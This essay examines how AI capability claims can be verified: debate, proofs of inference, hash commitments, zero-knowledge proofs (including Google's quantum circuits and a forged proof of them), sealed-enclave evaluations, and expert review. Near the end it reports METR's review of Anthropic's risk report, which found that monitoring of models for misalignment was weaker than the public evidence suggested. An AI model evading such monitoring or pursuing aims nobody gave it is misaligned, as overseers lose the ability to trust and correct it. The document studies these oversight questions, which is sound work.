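The theorems need an exactly defined task and a judge whose errors stay within known limits. In debates about human questions, an answer counts as correct if human judgement would support it, given enough time to examine every step. If doctors would wrongly judge a treatment harmful, as in Manheim's example, an honest debate might accurately establish that doctors would reject it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list judges who are wrong about some questions as an open problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) similarly notes that the classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, although a human verifier can make mistakes.

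Supporters of debate reply that a judge needs to be reliable only about small steps. Someone who can't choose a national strategy may still recognise whether a cited treaty contains a certain clause. Chen and colleagues suggest rewording a question, or asking several people and taking the majority view. If nine people are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 98% of the time. Supporters also expect critics to improve along with the systems they criticise, because both can be copies of the same model.

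Adding judges helps with careless mistakes, but it helps little when the judges all share a misconception, as with adding auditors. Debate could still help if the honest side can explain the misconception and the judge can follow the explanation.

Some expert judgements may also be impossible to break into small steps that a judge can check. An AI might recognise a cancer from a faint pattern across thousands of pixels, or prefer one research project to another because of many weak considerations that it can't list. It could be right and still lose the debate because nothing it could show the judge would settle the matter. Debate could therefore certify some superhuman answers in medicine, strategy and research, but failing to win a debate would not show that a system lacked the ability.

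### Proving which model ran

The question of whether a particular model produced an answer always has an exact definition. Running a model is a fixed calculation, mostly multiplications and additions, so methods such as sum-check suit it well. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) distinguishes proofs of correctness from two other kinds of proof. A "proof of inference" certifies that a given model returned a given output for a given input, and a "proof of learning" certifies that a developer trained a model on certain data with certain settings.

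A proof of inference is useful when the verifier doesn't trust the developer. If a company says that its new model diagnosed a patient unaided, the proof can rule out that a doctor edited the diagnosis or that a different model produced it. The verifier has to know which model the company means, so the company must first publish a commitment, a code that binds it to one exact model.

The proof does not show that the diagnosis is right. A model that tells every patient they are healthy could supply a valid proof of inference each time. The proof also does not show how many other attempts the company discarded.

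## Can an ability be certified while its output is kept secret?

A proof of inference shows which model produced an answer, but somebody still has to see the answer to judge it. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and that they had reported them to the US government. They did not name any algorithm, describe their methods or give the exact dates of the discoveries.

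Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the cipher AES. Publishing those attacks put nobody at risk because, unlike the December findings, they affected no system in use.

### What outsiders had to go on

If two companies find weaknesses separately, a mistake by one of them is less likely to explain the whole announcement. But outsiders could not confirm that the companies had worked separately, or tell from the announcement whether they had found the same weakness. If they found different ones, neither result confirms the other.

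On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners of systems that hold classified information to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to survive attacks by quantum computers. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other US bodies said the same day that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The NSA has the experts to check such a discovery, but it already wanted these systems to switch, so its order is only moderate evidence of how serious the discovery is.

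The clearest outside testimony came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". His agency had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. His statement is a second check only if British experts worked through the mathematics themselves rather than accepting the American conclusion.

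The companies also now aim to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, after previously expecting it to take several years. A hurried migration is expensive, so this is good evidence that they believe the threat is real. It is weaker evidence about these particular weaknesses, because the companies also expect AI to find more and point out that American laboratories are not the only ones looking.

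The rest was inference and hearsay, which Soghoian collected. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had been briefed and advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves, the two main types of public-key cryptography in use, were both affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out that the discovery might be a non-quantum attack on 256-bit elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that someone had broken one of these curves, P-256. These accounts are consistent with each other, but they may all come from the same few people.

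Together, this evidence makes a strong case that a real weakness exists, but a much weaker case that an AI showed superhuman ability. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the models found the flaws, but the companies wrote only that their researchers found them "while testing unreleased models". A model that finds an attack on its own has shown far more ability than one that helps experts find it.

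The human baseline is secret too. The NSA says it employs more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, and it guards its codebreaking successes closely. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but as Soghoian points out, only people with access to classified information can say whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses.

### Breaking a key on request

A company that can break a cipher can demonstrate this without explaining how. Public-key cryptography pairs a public key, which anyone may see, with a private key, which its owner keeps secret. An examiner could create a new pair and send the company only the public key. If the company returned the private key, the examiner could confirm it in a fraction of a second. The private key is a planted secret, but it avoids the usual weakness because the examiner creates the pair exactly as ordinary users do.

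The demonstration would reveal which algorithm was affected, so the company might perform it only for a few trusted people. The attack must also be practical to run. Schneier noted that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. An attack that reduced the work of finding a key from 2^128 steps to 2^100 would worry them, but it would still take about 40,000 years at a billion billion steps a second. In that case, the company could break only shorter keys and extrapolate to full-size ones, much as Google did with smaller quantum circuits. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the December discovery, which may mean that using it takes substantial resources.

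### Google's hidden circuits

Google's quantum researchers had faced a similar choice in March 2026. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a public key is made by adding a fixed point on a curve to itself a secret number of times. Peter Shor's quantum algorithm can recover that number, but only on a far larger quantum computer than anyone has built. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) announced circuits that would recover the secret number for Bitcoin's curve with fewer than half a million physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate.

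They did not publish the circuits. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, explained that they wanted others to be able to verify the warning without learning how to carry out the attack. An unsupported warning could itself do harm, because a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence. The team therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. It worked as follows:

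1. Google published a checking program that takes a circuit as its secret input.
2. The program computes a hash of the circuit, a short code that commits Google to that exact circuit.
3. It uses the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 test inputs, and simulates the circuit on each one. An ordinary computer can do this because this part of the attack uses only classical logic, which a quantum computer would apply to many inputs at once.
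4. It stops with an error if any answer is wrong or if the circuit uses more qubits or gates than Google claimed.
5. Other software turns a record of the whole run into equations, and produces a short proof that they hold.

Anyone can check the short proof, which establishes that Google had a circuit the program accepted. One of Google's two circuits used at most 1,175 error-corrected qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, the operations that account for most of the running time.

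A circuit that is wrong on 1% of inputs would pass every test with probability

0.99^9,024 ≈ 4 × 10^−40

or less than one in 10^39. An ordinary audit would not need nearly so many tests, since 500 would expose such a circuit more than 99% of the time. But Google ran the tests in private. A dishonest prover could change some unimportant detail of a bad circuit, which would produce new test inputs, and try again. With 500 tests, the circuit would pass about once in 150 attempts, and nobody would see the failures. With 9,024 tests, the prover could try a trillion versions a second for the age of the universe and almost certainly never succeed. A circuit that was wrong on only 0.1% of inputs could get through after about 8,000 attempts, but this hardly matters, because Shor's algorithm still works at least 99% of the time when 1% of the additions are wrong.

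The proof covers only the addition of two points. The full attack takes 28 such additions, each with another 196,608 gates to look up precomputed values. That makes (2,700,000 + 196,608) × 28, or about 81 million gates, which is within the 90 million that Google announced. This step uses published methods that experts can check. The estimates of half a million physical qubits and a running time of minutes also depend on assumptions about future hardware, which the proof does not cover.

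An AI company could use the same technique to show that it had an attack, but not that its model had found the attack. It would also have to say publicly what it was proving, though it could avoid singling out one algorithm by listing several and proving that it could attack at least one of them. The checking program would still have to run the attack, or enough of it to be convincing.

Google's proof itself relies on elliptic curves for its security, so someone with a large quantum computer could forge it, as Babbush and colleagues acknowledge. That was not a concern in March, because no such computer existed. But a company that claimed to have broken elliptic curves on ordinary computers would need another kind of proof, since sceptics could suspect it of using the attack to forge this one.

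### A forgery and an independent match

Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published a forged proof that appeared to beat both of Google's circuits. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the company had made no advance in quantum computing. Its engineer Keegan Ryan had found flaws that made the checking program miscount resource-intensive gates and accept steps that no quantum computer can perform. The table uses figures from *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) to compare the forgery with Google's circuits and those the French researcher André Schrottenloher published soon afterwards.

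| Circuit for adding two points | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | Zero-knowledge proof |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | Zero-knowledge proof |
| Trail of Bits | 1,164 | 0 | Forged proof |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Published circuit |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Published circuit |

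An expert would have been suspicious of a circuit with no Toffoli gates, but Ryan could have made the program report a believable number instead. The cryptography correctly certified that the program had accepted a circuit, but the program was faulty. Similarly, Lean can correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem. Google repaired the program, and the flaws did not affect Google's scientific claims. Ryan could find them because Google had published the program and hidden only the circuits.

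Schrottenloher's circuits appeared about two months after Google's proof. Gidney (2026), who had found the improvements at Google, congratulated him in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* and admitted that the secret had never been safe. The team had already published the main technique in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. Schrottenloher read the team's earlier papers and worked out the rest.

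Gidney gives three reasons to expect such secrets to fail in future. Announcing a hidden solution attracts many more people to the problem. Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, because nobody has to worry that the search is hopeless. And criminals or hostile governments learn from the announcement whom to threaten. He concludes that "we should just publish openly."

The proof therefore did not keep the method secret for long, but the claim it certified was true. Schrottenloher's circuits are now better evidence for it than the proof, because anyone can run them.

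Gidney's reasons also apply to the December announcement, since every rival laboratory learned from it that there was something to find. But his conclusion is harder to apply there. Google's circuits are useless until someone builds a large quantum computer, so defenders have time to respond after publication. If the December attacks run on existing computers, publishing them would help attackers immediately, while most of the internet still used the old algorithms.

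### What a published hash can prove

The hash in Google's proof was a commitment, and a company can also publish a hash without a proof. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short code, called a hash. Anyone who has the document can recompute the hash, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover the document from the hash or to find a different document with the same hash. If a company publishes a hash today and the document next year, readers can confirm that the document existed when the hash was published and has not changed since.

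The joint statement in the December case included no hash. One could later have settled which company had an attack first, or whether a company had made its claim more impressive afterwards. A hash of a very short document would have been unsafe, because outsiders could hash the names of likely algorithms until one matched. Adding a long random number to the document before hashing it prevents this.

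Anthropic already publishes hashes for another kind of secret finding. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview as strikingly capable at computer security. The model finds flaws in widely used software, and Anthropic (2026) lists them in a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. At first each entry shows little more than a hash and a date. Anthropic names the project and the type of flaw only after the project's developers have had time to fix it.

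Hashes can mislead if their owner can choose which ones to open. A company could publish hashes of a hundred contradictory predictions, then reveal only the one that came true. Anthropic's ledger reduces this risk by keeping withdrawn entries visible and labeled. The ledger's dates are less reliable, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. An outsider who wants proof of a date has to save a copy of the ledger.

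A hash also gives no evidence that the document is correct, since the hash of a false alarm looks no different from the hash of a real flaw. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the flaws that Anthropic's models had reported and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). Readers can trust the findings because the firms reproduced them. The ledger only stops Anthropic from changing the findings later.

### Testing a model in a sealed machine

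Sometimes the evaluator also needs to keep its test questions secret. An outside evaluator who tests a company's model over the internet has to send it the questions, and the company could then train future models on them. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but companies almost never share a model's weights, the numbers that define it.

In August 2026, Google and several partners tried a way around this problem. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test that hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators. The test used a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The machine also produced an attestation, a signed report of exactly which software it was running. Each side sent in its encrypted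 data only after approving the software.

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is small enough to run on one GPU. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that both used unpublished questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons and the Singapore institute.

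The attestation was supposed to establish that the approved software, and nothing else, handled the secrets. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* summarises the technical report, "Double Blind Evals", which identifies three places where the evaluators still had to trust Google:

- Some of Google's code stayed secret, so the evaluators could not inspect everything that ran. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
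- Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code and confirm that they got the same result, because each build uses Google's private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed the attestation and verified it.

These are reasonable compromises for a first trial. Google would have had to subvert its own security product to read a set of test questions, and it had little to gain from doing so. The compromises would matter more if a government were testing whether a model could help design weapons, because the questions might be dangerous.

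AVERI decrypted and graded the answers from its own test, then gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a score, so the public learned that the method works but not how well the model performed. Attestation establishes only which software ran, so it would not have shown that the grading was correct.

An enclave could in principle also test a secret attack like the ones announced in December. A company would put in its attack, outsiders would put in new public keys, and the enclave would output only the number of keys the attack broke. Outsiders who trusted the enclave could then accept the result without trusting the company.

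### Experts who see what the public cannot

The remaining option is to show the evidence to a few people whom others trust. The NSA and its British counterpart filled this role in December. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has filled it for Anthropic's assessments of the risks from its own models.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody had given them. They read an internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough, but they called the report "far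 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

This is a good argument for letting outsiders see private evidence, but the reviewers were only partly independent. They worked only from Anthropic's report and could not investigate for themselves. Anthropic could also have censored their review or blocked its publication, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say none of their conclusions changed.

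METR had much more access for its next assessment, which covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it was removing information that could help other AI developers. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have drawn a different conclusion from it, and readers can't tell whether they would have. METR used the same access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but it also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

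A verdict of this kind is only as reliable as the experts who give it, and they may depend on the company they are judging. AVERI accepts no money from leading AI companies or their executives, but it does accept free use of their models. Auditors will have more of this work from 2028, when an Illinois law will start requiring the largest AI developers to commission independent audits and publish summaries.

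The terms of access also affect how much outsiders can learn. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers know roughly how much they have to take on trust. The people briefed on the December discoveries seem to have had no such right. Soghoian understands that they are sworn to secrecy and that anyone who spoke publicly would risk being cut off from further information, so the public might not hear about it if one of them doubted the finding.
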